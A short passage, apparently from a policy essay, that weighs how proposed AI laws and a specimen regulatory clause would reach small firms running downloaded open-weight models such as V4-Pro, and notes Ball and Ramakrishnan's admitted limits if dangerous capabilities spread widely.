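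If the firm uses a model that runs on a large developer's servers, a law may help by requiring the developer to test its models in popular outside scaffolds and to watch for dangerous use. If the firm has instead downloaded V4-Pro, there may be no large developer able to do either.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and they say they have no very good answer if that happens. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

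The specimen clause would cover the small firm, because its test applies to the whole system and its duties fall on whoever assembles that system. But a regulator can only test a system it knows about, and it may never learn of a firm that uses its scaffold privately.
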